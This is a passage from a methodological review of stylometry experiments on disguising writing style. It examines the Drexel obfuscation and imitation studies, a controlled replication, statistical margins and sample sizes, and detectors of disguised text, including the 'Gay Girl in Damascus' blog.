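If a writer splits every sentence in two in a 500-word passage of 20 sentences, the number of sentences rises to 40 and their average length falls from 25 words to 12.5. Both readability measures then score the passage as easier to read. The Gunning-Fog index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. It adds the average sentence length to the percentage of long words and multiplies the total by 0.4, so splitting the sentences lowers it by 0.4 × 12.5, or five years. The Flesch-Kincaid test also depends on sentence length. Choosing plainer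 words lowers the number of characters and the syllables per word, which makes the text still easier to read. Together, these two changes alter six of the measurements, and neither requires any knowledge of stylometry.

Writeprints-Static does not include sentence length. Splitting sentences changes some of its counts, but most of its 557 features are function words, and a person who decides to write simply is unlikely to plan how often she uses "of". She would have to change many small habits at once to change most of the features.

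The number of features is only part of the explanation, because the synonym program compares a large vocabulary and its accuracy still fell to around chance. The program ignores the 319 most common English words, which leaves mainly words that people choose deliberately and that change with the subject. The most important factor is probably whether one conscious decision can change many features at once. Before recruiting anyone, a tester could check for this weakness by splitting the sentences in a few ordinary texts and counting how many features change.

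### The same essays and 1,080 methods

Juola and Vescovi (2011), in *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*, reused texts from the first experiment to find out whether the Drexel team had simply chosen weak programs. Only 12 of the 15 sets of essays were available, because Brennan and Greenstadt could not get permission to publish the rest. Juola and Vescovi combined eight ways of cleaning up a text, 15 kinds of feature and nine decision rules into 1,080 methods. Each method used only the 50 most common items of its type, such as the 50 most common character trigrams. The candidate authors were the 12 essay writers for obfuscation, and the same 12 plus McCarthy for imitation.

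The averages for all the methods and for some of the feature types were as follows:

| Features | Correct on obfuscated essays | Correct on imitations | Imitations attributed to McCarthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| All 1,080 methods | 9.9% | 4.0% | 47.8% |
| Character trigrams | 21.3% | 4.7% | 40.2% |
| Character bigrams | 16.1% | 1.2% | 65.4% |
| Parts of speech | 12.0% | 5.2% | 59.1% |
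| Function words | 11.6% | 5.3% | 49.3% |
| All words | 7.9% | 1.4% | 57.4% |
| Word trigrams | 9.7% | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Many methods did better than chance on the obfuscated essays, and the best attributed five of the twelve correctly, or 42%. Juola and Vescovi explain why character sequences performed best with the usual argument that writers cannot easily control them. They observe that an editor can reasonably ask an author to use American spelling, but not to keep the letter "e" below 10% of the text.

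The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. A random guesser would get at least five of twelve essays right about 0.2% of the time. That score would be impressive for a single method chosen in advance, but about two of 1,080 independent random guessers would achieve it. Character trigrams do seem to stand out, since 26 of the 28 most successful methods used them. However, many of those methods differ only in details such as whether they ignore capital letters, so if trigrams happened to suit these twelve essays, those methods would all benefit together.

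Juola and Vescovi accept that no method was significantly better than chance by the usual statistical standard, and they call this "a negative result". Yet they write in their abstract that many of the better methods are effective against deception. Similarly, Wang describes Juola and Vescovi's earlier study of 160 methods as finding accuracy noticeably above chance in general, but they cite it as confirming that disguise works. With 12 essays, both readings are possible, because an average accuracy of 9.9% is 1.2 correct answers and random guessing would give one.

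A faulty classifier can make a disguise look successful. One of the nine decision rules attributed every imitation to McCarthy, whichever features it used. On the obfuscated essays, the same rule always got exactly one in twelve right, the score a program would get by giving every text the same name. Leaving out the 120 methods with this rule lowers the average share of imitations attributed to McCarthy from 48% to 41%. Before counting an imitation as a success, a tester should check how often the program names the target when nobody is imitating him.

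### Asking strangers to rewrite a text

A writer can also have somebody else disguise their text. Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik (2014), in *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing*, tried this with reviews from Yelp, a site where people rate restaurants and other businesses. For each of 40 authors, they treated five reviews as anonymous and another 95 as known writing. Their program compared letter trigrams and pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. Given all five of an author's anonymous reviews together, it picked the right author 95% of the time from the pool of 40, and 77.5% of the time when the researchers added other reviewers to make a pool of 1,000.

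The researchers then asked Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite the 200 anonymous reviews in their own words, keeping the meaning and all proper names. Five workers rewrote each review, for an average of $0.12 per rewrite. The researchers chose one rewrite of each review at random and ran the program again on those. Accuracy fell to 55% with 40 candidates and to 10% with 1,000.

Most workers kept the outline of the review and changed individual sentences. They replaced words with synonyms, reordered words, or switched between active and passive voice. Other workers compared 100 rewrites with the originals and rated them an average of 4.29 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

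That score applies only to rewrites that had passed inspection. Almishari and colleagues accepted 882 of the 1,000 submissions and rejected the others because they were too short or too long, changed the meaning, made no sense or stayed too close to the original. A reviewer who used such a service would have to check the rewrites herself. She would also have to show her original text to a stranger, which might be harmless for a restaurant review but very risky for a leak.

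Accuracy was 55%, much higher than on the Drexel essays with the same number of candidates. Wang attributes this mainly to the amount of known writing the program could learn from, which averaged 14,751 words per author, about twice as much as in the second Drexel experiment. The instructions may also have helped the program, because they required workers to keep proper names. A rewritten review of a restaurant in Phoenix still contained the letters of "Phoenix", so someone who reviews mostly Phoenix restaurants would remain easier to find.

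Rewriting a stranger's review also takes a different ability from disguising one's own, because the workers never had the author's habits to suppress. Their results therefore cannot show how well the authors would have disguised their own reviews.

### New text or old text

The Drexel participants wrote new texts, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers in Almishari and colleagues' study edited existing ones. Writing a new text gives participants the same freedom as someone planning an anonymous letter. Editing is more realistic for someone who has already written a report and now wants to publish it without her name. It also lets a tester compare the two versions to check whether the disguise preserved the meaning, which isn't possible with a new description of a neighbourhood because there is no original.

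This difference may explain a disagreement about how hard manual disguise is. Brennan and colleagues stress that amateurs succeeded within an hour, but *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, by Gröndahl and Asokan, argues that manual obfuscation is difficult, slow and requires a good grasp of linguistic subtleties. Someone who can write anything she likes about her street may find it easy to use short sentences. Shortening the sentences in a detailed complaint about accounting fraud without losing an important qualification would be harder. The Drexel results are good evidence about fairly free writing, but Brennan and colleagues suggest that disguise may work less well in subjects that give writers less freedom.

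### Skill and feedback

Brennan and colleagues observed that some participants disguised their writing badly. An average accuracy hides such differences. An accuracy of about 15% for 45 writers could mean that the classifier identifies each writer in about 15% of the pools, or that it always identifies seven writers and never identifies the other 38. Those seven would be in danger each time they wrote, probably without knowing it. A tester can distinguish these cases by asking people for several disguised texts instead of one and reporting how often the classifier identifies each writer across the pools.

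The Drexel participants received no feedback from the classifiers, so they could not tell which group they belonged to. The Drexel researchers later developed Anonymouth, a program to help people write anonymously. It compares a draft with the user's earlier writing and with other people's, and suggests changes. According to Wang, ten users who followed its advice reduced the accuracy of a Basic-9 classifier by 70%.

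However, the advice was based on the same nine features as the classifier, and nobody had tested the edited texts against a program that used a richer set. When the developers tried more features, users found the suggestions hard to follow. People using Anonymouth also wrote longer sentences and made their texts harder to read, whereas people who disguised their writing without software had made it simpler. A tester would therefore need both assisted and unaided disguises to cover people with and without access to such a tool. Wang's example of someone without access is an employee at a financial firm who wants to expose wrongdoing but can only use computers that her employer monitors.

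## Separating disguise from a change of topic

With 40 candidate authors, the support vector machine from the second Drexel experiment is right about 82% of the time in cross-validation and about 15% of the time on obfuscated essays. This 67-point drop includes the effects of topic and genre as well as disguise, because the essays differed from the training texts in all three. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* treats the original result as the effect of disguise, describing a fall from over 80% to less than 10% caused by including the obfuscated passages.

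Suppose a participant submits three term papers on marine biology, which the researchers cut into 500-word passages. In cross-validation, the program might train on three passages from a paper about coral reefs and then have to identify the author of a fourth passage from the same paper. The participant then describes her street for a college application. She addresses the reader as "you" and explains where the bakery is, which she never does in her term papers. The program may fail to recognise her even if she made no attempt to disguise her writing.

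This is a known hazard in ordinary authorship work. One of Wang's conditions for identifying an author is that the disputed text should roughly match the known samples in genre, in register (the style that suits a social situation, such as a formal report or a chat) and in how the writer entered the text. A personal description of a neighbourhood doesn't match a scholarly essay in genre or register.

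To separate the two effects, a tester needs a third measurement. Let V be the cross-validated accuracy on the earlier writing, D the accuracy on disguised essays, and C the accuracy on essays by people who did the same writing task without any instruction to disguise their style. Then

V − D = (V − C) + (C − D)

The first bracket is the loss without any disguise, and the second is the further loss when people try to disguise their writing. The Drexel researchers measured V and D but had no control group, so they could not calculate C and in effect attributed the whole loss to disguise.

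### Rerunning the original analysis

Wang and colleagues began with a reproduction, repeating the original analysis on the original data. The Drexel paper did not give the settings of the support vector machine, so they tried a range of settings on the training texts and found many that worked about equally well. They could not recover the original lists of common character sequences or parts of speech, so they used close substitutes. Their cross-validated accuracy was still virtually identical to the original figure.

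They also added two classifiers that the Drexel team had not used. One applied logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of each category, to the rates of 512 function words. The other was RoBERTa. Accuracy again fell sharply on both kinds of disguised essay, so a programming error or a lucky choice of settings probably did not cause the original result.

Reproducing the experiment could not correct its design, though. None of the 45 Drexel participants had described their neighbourhood in their usual style, so reanalysing their essays could not supply C.

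### The same essay with and without disguise

Wang and colleagues therefore ran a replication with new participants. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk between March and June 2019 and asked each for about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, as the Drexel team had done. They paid more than the Drexel team, offering $7 plus a possible $3 bonus for careful work. Anyone can download the resulting essays as the Riddell-Juola corpus. Wang and colleagues published the journal version of their results in August 2026, but the essays date from before chatbots that can rewrite an essay were widely available, so the participants very probably wrote them unaided.

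Everyone in the replication wrote one essay of about 500 words on the same subject, the neighbourhood description for a college application. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three groups. The control group received only the subject. The obfuscation group also received the original instruction to hide their style, and the imitation group received one to write like Cormac McCarthy. After exclusions, the control group had 21 writers, the obfuscation group 27 and the imitation group 17.

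Random assignment means that the groups differ only by chance before they start writing. If participants could pick their own group, confident writers might volunteer to imitate McCarthy, and they may be easier or harder to identify for other reasons. Using a single subject removes another problem with the original experiment, which set a different subject for each kind of disguise.

The support vector machine identified the true author in the following shares of cases:

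| Candidates | Chance level | Control | Obfuscation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 48.9% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 36.6% | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 32.3% | 7.4% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 30.2% | 4.3% | (only 17 writers) |

Even the control figures are low by the usual standards of authorship attribution. With only five candidates, the program was wrong about half the time on essays whose writers were not told to hide anything. It still did much better than guessing, but it lost most of that advantage when people obfuscated. With ten candidates, it beat chance by 26.6 points on control essays and by 4.0 points on obfuscated ones, a drop of about 85%. Imitation reduced the advantage by about 57%.

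These figures measure the effect of asking people to disguise their style, which may be smaller than the effect of a serious attempt. Riddell and colleagues suspect that many of the original Drexel participants put little time into their disguises, and the same could be true of the replication. If one in five obfuscators ignored the instruction and the program identified them as often as the control group, then it identified the others only about 8% of the time, since the overall rate was 14.0%.

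The comparison also has a weakness that random assignment does not remove. The program chose among the 21 control writers for each control essay and among the 27 obfuscators for each obfuscated essay. If the control writers happened to have more distinctive styles, they would be easier for the program to tell apart with or without disguise. By chance, the program also had about 10% less known writing to learn from for each control writer, which would make them harder to tell apart. A tester can avoid both problems by putting everyone's earlier writing into one shared candidate pool.

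### Dividing the loss

With ten candidates, C − D for obfuscation is 36.6 − 14.0, or 22.6 points. Calculating V − C also requires V, the cross-validated accuracy on the new participants' earlier writing, which Wang and colleagues plot but don't give as numbers. Riddell and colleagues reported 60% for the same corpus with 48 candidates, using only function words. Ten candidates are easier to tell apart than 48, so V for ten is very probably above 60%.

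If V were exactly 60%, the total loss would be 46 points, of which 23.4 would have nothing to do with disguise. If V were 80%, which is more plausible for such a small pool, the total loss would be 66 points, of which 43.4 would have nothing to do with disguise. So at least half of the apparent effect, and perhaps two thirds, probably comes from the change of topic, genre and writing conditions. If we compare with cross-validation, we wrongly attribute this share to disguise.

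Every number is available for the 48-candidate test. Riddell and colleagues pooled the control writers and obfuscators and tried two simple classifiers, both using 512 function words. They applied the same methods to the 45 Drexel participants.

| Essays | Cross-validated accuracy on earlier writing | Logistic regression on the essays | Support vector machine on the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication, control | 60% | 9.5% (2 of 21) | 4.8% (1 of 21) |
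| Replication, obfuscation | 60% | 7.4% (2 of 27) | 7.4% (2 of 27) |
| Drexel, obfuscation | 67% | 4.4% (2 of 45) | 8.9% (4 of 45) |

Accuracy fell by about 60 points on the Drexel essays, but it fell nearly as much in the replication when nobody had asked the writers to disguise their writing. Logistic regression lost 52.6 points in the replication, 50.5 of them without any disguise. The support vector machine did slightly worse on ordinary essays than on obfuscated ones. Riddell and colleagues even suggested treating the obfuscated Drexel essays as essentially ordinary essays on a fixed topic.

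That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. Chance accuracy with 48 candidates is 2.1%, so if a classifier identifies only 9.5% of ordinary writers, disguise can't lower its accuracy much. One more correct answer among the 21 control essays would raise the result by almost five percentage points. A test like this can show that a change of topic is enough to defeat a classifier, but it is a poor way to find out whether disguise works. Testing disguise requires a classifier that is accurate enough on control essays for its accuracy to fall further. The smaller pools in the later analysis met this condition. With 20 candidates, the program was right about six times as often as chance on control essays.

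An online atlas of replication studies lists the outcome for Brennan and colleagues' experiment as "mixed". That is a reasonable one-word summary, because the replication supports the claim that untrained people can mislead a classifier but not the effect size that the original comparison implied.

Accuracy on a new topic can be higher than the cross-validated figure. Riddell and colleagues also tested essays by 13 students on the set topic of "work". Logistic regression identified 31% of the students, compared with 18% in cross-validation on their earlier essays. This is probably because each student had supplied only about 2,600 words, so holding out one text at a time left very little to train on, while the final test used all the earlier writing. Testers therefore can't correct an old study's results by subtracting a fixed amount for the change of topic.

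### Which comparison a user needs

An employee who sends an anonymous complaint benefits from the change of topic as well as from any disguise. If her employer has only her technical reports, the best estimate of her risk is D, whatever causes the classifier's errors. How much of the loss comes from the topic and how much from the disguise matters when applying the result to a different situation.

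If the anonymous text is also a technical report, it resembles the employee's known writing, so she loses much of the protection that a change of genre would have given her. The replication does not directly estimate her risk, because nobody in it disguised a text of the same kind as their earlier writing. Someone who had read only that disguise reduces accuracy from 82% to 15% might overestimate her safety.

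Subtracting 22.6 points from the cross-validated accuracy would also be wrong, because the effect of disguise may depend on how well the classifier would otherwise have done. If the classifier recognises an author's reports partly by her technical vocabulary, she may be unable to hide it without changing the content. On the other hand, a classifier that starts at 80% has more accuracy to lose than one that starts at 36.6%. A tester could ask some participants to write on a familiar subject and others on a new one, with and without disguise. Comparing these four groups would show whether disguise reduces accuracy more for one kind of subject than for the other.

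### A thousand pools, 48 writers

Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of candidates for each pool size and compared the accuracies of the control and disguise sets with a Mann-Whitney test, which tests whether values from one group tend to be larger than values from another. All 38 comparisons in the paper, including some for machine-translated essays, were significant at p < 0.001 after a correction for testing several strategies, so the differences in the accuracy table above look almost certain.

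As in the Drexel analysis, though, the 1,000 values are not independent, because the pools reuse the same few essays. With 20 candidates, each control pool leaves out only one of the 21 people, so the pools are almost identical. There are only 21 such pools, so 1,000 draws include each one about 48 times.

The effect sizes have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. For obfuscation, d rises from 1.12 with five candidates to 6.89 with 20, a value that would be extremely large in most research on people. But the difference in accuracy grows only from 19.5 to 25.9 points. Dividing each difference by its d shows that the spread shrinks from about 17 points to about 4. Larger pools overlap more, so their accuracies vary less, which raises d even if disguise works no better.

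Using several classifiers doesn't solve the problem either. The function-word model gave similar results to the support vector machine, and RoBERTa never did better on disguised essays than on control essays with the same number of candidates. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one set of features, but all three classifiers were tested on the same few dozen essays.

Random assignment happened to people, so the number of people should determine the margin of error. The following rough calculation is not in the paper. If the classifier identifies a share p of n writers, the standard error of p, treating writers as independent, is at most about

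√(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula gives a maximum standard error because it assumes the program identifies each writer either in every pool or in none. For the 21 control writers with ten candidates, it gives √(0.366 × 0.634/21), or 10.5 points. For the 27 obfuscators, it gives √(0.14 × 0.86/27), or 6.7 points. The standard error of the difference is √(10.5² + 6.7²), or about 12.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 24 points.

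The margin of error on the measured difference of 22.6 points could therefore be as large as 24 points either way. On this cautious calculation, the data at ten candidates do not quite rule out that obfuscation had no effect. The true margin may be much smaller. If the program identified most writers in some pools and missed them in others, their individual rates would be closer together. With a typical spread of 30 points among control writers and 20 among obfuscators, for example, the margin would be about 15 points, and the difference would be clearly significant. Anyone should be able to settle this by calculating each writer's rate from the public data.

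The calculation also leaves out some things that could make the margin larger. Whether the program identifies one person depends partly on who else is in the pool, so the results for different writers are not fully independent. The formula is inaccurate for small groups, especially when p is near zero. It also does not account for how many strategies and pool sizes the researchers examined. They did not preregister the analysis, so no published plan named the main comparison before they saw the data.

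The evidence is stronger at 20 candidates, where the same formula gives a margin of about 21 points and the difference is 25.9. The program identified roughly six of 21 control writers and one of 27 obfuscators. If disguise had made no difference, the same seven people would have been identified whichever group they were in, and random assignment would have put at least six of them in the control group only about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that obfuscation worked, though far weaker than the published p-values imply.

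The data on imitation are much less informative because there were few imitators. The difference at ten candidates is 15.1 points, and the margin could be as large as 28. This result is compatible with imitation being a useful disguise, but the size of any effect is very uncertain.

### Accuracy below chance

With 20 candidates, the program identified 4.3% of obfuscators, slightly less than the 5.0% that random guessing would achieve. The difference is far too small to interpret, because guessing would identify 1.35 of the 27 writers on average and 4.3% corresponds to 1.16.

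Disguise alone can still make a classifier do worse than chance. Suppose an employee usually writes long sentences full of commas, while her colleagues' styles vary. To hide, she writes short sentences without commas. Her note now resembles almost anybody else's writing more than her own, so the classifier ranks her near the bottom of its list of likely authors and names her less often than random guessing would.

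If a classifier always named the wrong person, it would be as useful with two suspects as one that is always right, because the employer could pick the other person. With 20 suspects, the employer could rule out only the person named, which would leave 19.

Including the target of an imitation in the candidate pool can also push accuracy below chance. Juola and Vescovi's methods correctly attributed only 4.0% of imitations on average, but they chose McCarthy so often that only 52.2% of their answers were left for the 12 real candidates, or 4.4% each if spread evenly. The low accuracy therefore mainly reflects how often the methods chose McCarthy, and is little evidence that imitators moved further from their own style than from the other candidates' styles.

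### Why the ranking reversed

Obfuscation worked better than imitation in the replication, the reverse of the Drexel result. Wang and colleagues suggest the results may differ because Mechanical Turk workers vary in how well they can disguise their writing, or because the change of subject made imitation harder.

The second reason fits the argument for a control group. Drexel participants imitated McCarthy while narrating their day in the third person, a task further from a scholarly essay than describing a neighbourhood. Some of the apparent success of imitation may have come from this difference. In the replication, both groups described a neighbourhood, so imitators lost that advantage. Writing a college application in the style of a bleak novel may also be harder than narrating a day that way, so some people may have stopped trying.

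Before looking for a cause, a tester should ask whether the ranking changed at all. With ten candidates, the replication's obfuscation and imitation figures differ by 7.5 points. With writers as the unit of analysis, the margin of error for this difference could be about 23 points, so a few unusually skilled obfuscators or clumsy imitators could have produced it. The replication therefore gives no good reason to prefer either method.

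### A better design and how many writers it needs

Collecting only one essay from each person was inefficient, because every participant also had to find 6,500 words of earlier writing. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues recommend a more efficient design, in which each person writes several essays and the researchers randomly assign the subject and strategy for each. One participant might describe her neighbourhood normally and obfuscate an essay about her first job, while another does the reverse. Across many people, each subject would appear about equally often with each strategy.

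The order should be random too, because habits from a disguised essay may carry over into an ordinary one and make disguise look less effective than it is. Collecting the essays on different days would reduce this risk.

With one essay per person, a tester can estimate the necessary number of writers from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between C and D at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

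n = 7.84 × [C(1 − C) + D(1 − D)]/(C − D)²

The accuracies go into the formula as fractions, such as 0.366. The number 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of success. Like the earlier margins, the result is a cautious one, because it assumes that the program identifies each writer in all pools or none. If the ten-candidate figures from the replication were the true accuracies, a new test would need the following numbers:

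| Comparison | Difference | Writers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Control and obfuscation | 22.6 points | 55 |
| Control and imitation | 15.1 points | 138 |
| Obfuscation and imitation | 7.5 points | 404 |

The first comparison needs about twice as many writers per group as the replication had. The last would need more than 800 people in total, which is a good reason to doubt rankings from small experiments. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of writers needed.

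If every participant writes one ordinary and one obfuscated essay, about 55 people in total could replace the two groups of 55, even if a person's two results are unrelated. People with distinctive habits are probably easier to identify in both essays, so comparing each person's two results removes some of the variation between people. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between the two results, about 39 people would be enough.

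Adding essays from the same people improves the estimate of how often the classifier identifies people in general less than adding new people does. If the classifier always identifies one participant and never identifies another, ten more essays from each would add almost nothing to that estimate.

The analysis should keep each person's essays together. For each writer, a tester can average the classifier's results over all the pools, separately for ordinary and disguised essays, and subtract the disguised average from the ordinary one. This gives one difference per person. To see how easily chance could produce the average difference, the tester can randomly swap the "ordinary" and "disguised" labels within each writer's pair, recalculate the average, and repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of relabellings that give an average difference at least as large as the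 real one.

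## Testing whether disguise can be detected

A classifier might detect that a text is disguised even if it cannot identify the writer. Juola compares this to detective fiction, where it is easy to see that the murderer has wiped the weapon clean but much harder to identify him.

A reliable detector of disguise would have at least two uses. It could screen out suspicious texts, so that the attribution program gives no answer for them. Wang notes that some programs already abstain when their confidence is low, but that doesn't help if a disguised text closely resembles somebody else's writing. Juola also suggests using a detector in court. If a defence lawyer asks whether someone could have imitated his client's style, an expert could answer that an imitation would have left traces and that the text has none. This use requires a detector that rarely misses an imitation.

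### A detector trained on the Drexel texts

Afroz and colleagues trained a classifier to sort documents into three classes: regular, imitation and obfuscation. It had to learn what different people's disguises have in common, rather than the habits of any one person. The texts came from 68 participants in the two Drexel experiments, and the researchers compared three sets of features:

- The first was a selection of 707 Writeprints features, including the most frequent words and phrases.
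- The second had 20 features that earlier studies had linked to lying, such as the numbers of long words, tentative words and references to oneself.
- The third was Basic-9, the small set that the Drexel neural network used.

They measured performance by tenfold cross-validation, with a support vector machine for the first set and a decision tree for the other two.

| Features | Overall F-measure | Obfuscations recognised | Imitations recognised | Regular documents wrongly flagged |
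|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writeprints | 96.6% | 86.1% | 82.9% | 1.5% |
| Lying | 92% | 59.5% | 70.7% | 3.8% |
| Basic-9 | 89% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 3.2% |

The F-measure is the F1 score written as a percentage. If P is precision and R is recall, it equals 2PR/(P + R). The Writeprints detector had a precision of 93.2% and a recall of 86.1% for obfuscation, which gives an F-measure of 89.5%. Its F-measure was 85% for imitation and 98% for regular documents.

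The overall figure of 96.6% is an average weighted by the size of each class. Given the three class scores, about 87% of the documents must have been regular, so the overall figure mostly measures how well the detector handled regular writing. Basic-9, for example, scored 89% overall even though it missed two thirds of the obfuscations.

Cross-validation may also have made false alarms look too rare. The researchers divided the documents at random, so most people had passages in both the training and the test parts. A regular passage from someone's term paper is easy to classify if the detector was trained on other passages from the same paper labeled "regular". In use, the detector would classify writing by people who were not in its training data.

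Juola tested that situation with the 12 published sets of essays from the first Drexel experiment. He trained his program on nine of the writers and McCarthy, then tested it on the other three writers. For each test passage, the program found the most similar training passage, judged by character trigrams, and copied its label. It recognised five of the six disguised passages but wrongly flagged six of the 28 ordinary ones (21%). Guessing would do this well less than 1% of the time if the passages were independent, but they came from only three people. The two studies used different programs and amounts of text, so the new writers may not be the only reason for the higher rate of false alarms. Still, a tester should keep all of a person's texts together, in either the training set or the test set.

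### When disguise is rare

Suppose a company screens 10,000 letters, 100 (1%) of which are disguised. At the rates given for it, the Writeprints detector would flag 86 of these, along with 1.5% of the 9,900 ordinary letters, or about 149. Of the 235 people whose letters were flagged, 63% would not have disguised their writing.

The share of flags that are right depends on the share of disguised texts, q, the detector's recall, r, and its false positive rate, f:

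precision = qr/(qr + (1 − q)f)

The following table applies this formula to both detectors:

| Share of texts disguised | Correct flags at the rates of Afroz and colleagues | Correct flags at the rates of Juola |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 37% | 4% |
| 10% | 86% | 30% |

At least 1.7% of the texts would have to be disguised for half of the first detector's flags to be right, and about 20% for half of the second's. In Juola's test, five of the eleven flags were right. He calls this something of an artifact, because the test set contained many more honest texts than deceptive ones. But 18% of his test texts were disguised, probably a much larger share than most employers or editors would see, so a smaller proportion of flags would usually be right in practice.

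Whether this matters depends on what happens to a flagged text. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts with 100 disguised, an attribution program named the wrong person for 86 of the 100. If the company withheld every text that the Writeprints detector flagged, about 14 disguised texts would remain. The program would misattribute about 12 of them, assuming that the detector is equally likely to flag texts the program would get right and wrong. About 14 ordinary texts would also be withheld. That would be a good tradeoff if the company used the detector only for screening, but disciplining their writers for hiding something would be unacceptable. Juola warns that detectable disguise may itself look suspicious to anyone who thinks that innocent people have no reason to hide.

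### Parodies of Hemingway and Faulkner

To see whether their detector worked beyond the Drexel texts, Afroz and colleagues also tried it on 33 winning entries from two contests for parodies of Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner, along with 32 genuine excerpts. When they trained and tested the Writeprints detector on these texts, it recognised 93.9% of the parodies but also flagged 19.4% of the genuine excerpts.

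When they trained the detector on the Drexel texts instead, it recognised only 57.1% of the parodies as imitations. This figure is hard to interpret because they do not report how often the detector flagged genuine Hemingway or Faulkner. It might have flagged much genuine fiction too, because its training examples of regular writing were mostly formal papers, while its examples of imitation were stories about somebody's day.

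The contest winners were probably better imitators than the Drexel participants. In a test with McCarthy, Hemingway and Faulkner as the possible authors, a classifier attributed 84% of the Hemingway parodies to Hemingway and 67% of the Faulkner parodies to Faulkner, but only 47% of the Mechanical Turk workers' imitations to McCarthy. The winners also had more to gain than the workers, since the Hemingway prize included a trip to Florence. However, the two groups imitated different authors, and the contest judges had already removed the weaker parodies.

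Parodists also want readers to notice their exaggeration, whereas a forger would try to avoid exaggerating. In one of the Hemingway entries, the hero's first big hunt yields nine penguins along with the lions and elephants. Serious forgeries could therefore be harder to detect than these parodies.

Juola (2019), in *Is “Fake” a Writing Style?*, reported similar difficulties in telling real Hemingway and Faulkner from parodies. Character sequences worked fairly well, but word use and punctuation did not seem to. His program flagged 10–15% of natural writing and often mistook parodies for natural writing, especially those of Hemingway. If 1% of texts were disguised, a detector with a 10% false positive rate would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the texts it flagged, even if it caught every disguised one.

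These misses weaken the argument for using a detector in court. Suppose a judge initially puts the probability of imitation at 50%, and the detector catches 57.1% of imitations and wrongly flags 1.5% of genuine texts. If it does not flag the disputed text, the probability of imitation falls only to 0.429/(0.429 + 0.985), or 30%. The expert could say that the program found no trace of imitation, but could not say that an imitation would have left a trace the program could find.

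### The "Gay Girl in Damascus" blog

The Drexel participants disguised their style for an hour or less. Afroz and colleagues wanted to know whether they could detect a disguise that someone had kept up for years, so they studied Thomas MacMaster, the American behind the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus". He had been posting in an online discussion group since 2006 as a Syrian woman named Amina Arraf, and also posted there under his own name.

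The detector classified all of the writer's discussion posts as regular, including those he wrote as Amina. An ordinary attribution program attributed none of Amina's posts in the group to him. He used more capital letters and modal verbs (such as "could" and "might") as Amina, and wrote longer sentences with more adjectives and adverbs as himself. These results suggest that someone writing in a practised persona can mislead both kinds of program.

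On the blog itself, the detector flagged 14% of the passages, 22 as imitation and 13 as obfuscation. Afroz and colleagues describe this as below the error rate and therefore probably random, but they do not say which error rate they mean. The figure is about nine times the 1.5% of regular documents flagged in cross-validation. Either the detector picked up something real in a few of the posts, or it raises many more false alarms on blogs than on formal papers. Ordinary blog posts about Syria by other people would help to decide between these explanations, but the test did not include any.

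Attribution worked better on the blog than on the discussion posts. The program chose between MacMaster, his wife Britta Froelicher, whom people also suspected, and "Amina" as a separate author. It attributed 54% of the passages to MacMaster, ten to Froelicher, and the rest to Amina. The researchers conclude that a false style is difficult to maintain over a long period.

That is plausible, but MacMaster may simply have made less effort to change his style on the blog, where he mainly needed readers to believe in Amina's life. In that case, a detector would have had little stylistic disguise to find. The result is also weaker evidence of authorship than it seems, because the program compared so few candidates. A blog by an unrelated American with an interest in Syria might also have matched MacMaster better than the other two.

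### Disguise or a description of a street?

Every obfuscated text in the Drexel collection described a neighbourhood, whereas the regular documents were formal papers. A program could therefore do well by recognising the writing task, even if it could not detect disguise.

Afroz and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that their detector performed about as well without the features that reflect content. They add that most of the features that best distinguished disguised from regular documents were function words, which earlier research had found to be independent of content. Each participant's regular writing also covered several topics, yet attribution programs still recognised the author.

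These are good replies to the claim that the detector simply looked for words such as "street" and "bakery". They do not rule out an effect of genre, because function words depend on a text's purpose and how it addresses its reader. The obfuscated texts used "I", "my", "there", "are" and "you" more often than the regular ones, but an undisguised description of a neighbourhood might use all five, as in "There are two bakeries on my street, and I can show you both." Similarly, "he", "she", "her" and "herself" were among the best signs of imitation, which the third-person task would explain.

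The reply about attribution has a similar weakness. Anna's papers on coral reefs and tax law differ in topic, but both are formal. A program that recognises her writing in both may still have trouble telling whether an informal description she wrote is disguised or merely informal.

Some of the other signs look more promising. Spellings such as "alot", "theres" and "cuz" distinguished the obfuscated texts, perhaps because educated people were pretending to be careless. But the participants may also have typed these new texts quickly, whereas they had probably checked the papers they submitted as regular writing.

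The researchers' method of ranking features also gives prominence to rare spellings. They used the information gain ratio, (H(C) − H(C|f))/H(f), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(C) is the uncertainty about a document's class, H(C|f) is the uncertainty that remains once the feature is known, and H(f) is the uncertainty about the feature.

For example, in a collection of 50 regular and 50 disguised essays, the initial uncertainty about whether an essay is disguised is 1 bit. If "alot" occurs in ten essays, all disguised, knowing whether an essay contains it removes 0.11 bits. If 50 essays use "there" often, and 40 of those are disguised, knowing whether an essay does so removes 0.28 bits. Dividing each reduction by the feature's own uncertainty, 0.47 bits for "alot" and 1 bit for "there", gives ratios of 0.23 and 0.28. The two features have similar scores, although "there" removes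 more than twice as much uncertainty across the whole collection. A high place in the ranking therefore doesn't show that a misspelling accounts for much of the detector's success.

### Testing the detector on undisguised essays

A tester could check the topic explanation directly by training a detector on the Drexel texts and running it on the 21 control essays and 27 obfuscated ones from the replication by Wang and colleagues. The detector would be detecting disguise if it flagged most of the obfuscated essays and few of the control essays, but neighbourhood descriptions if it flagged most of both.

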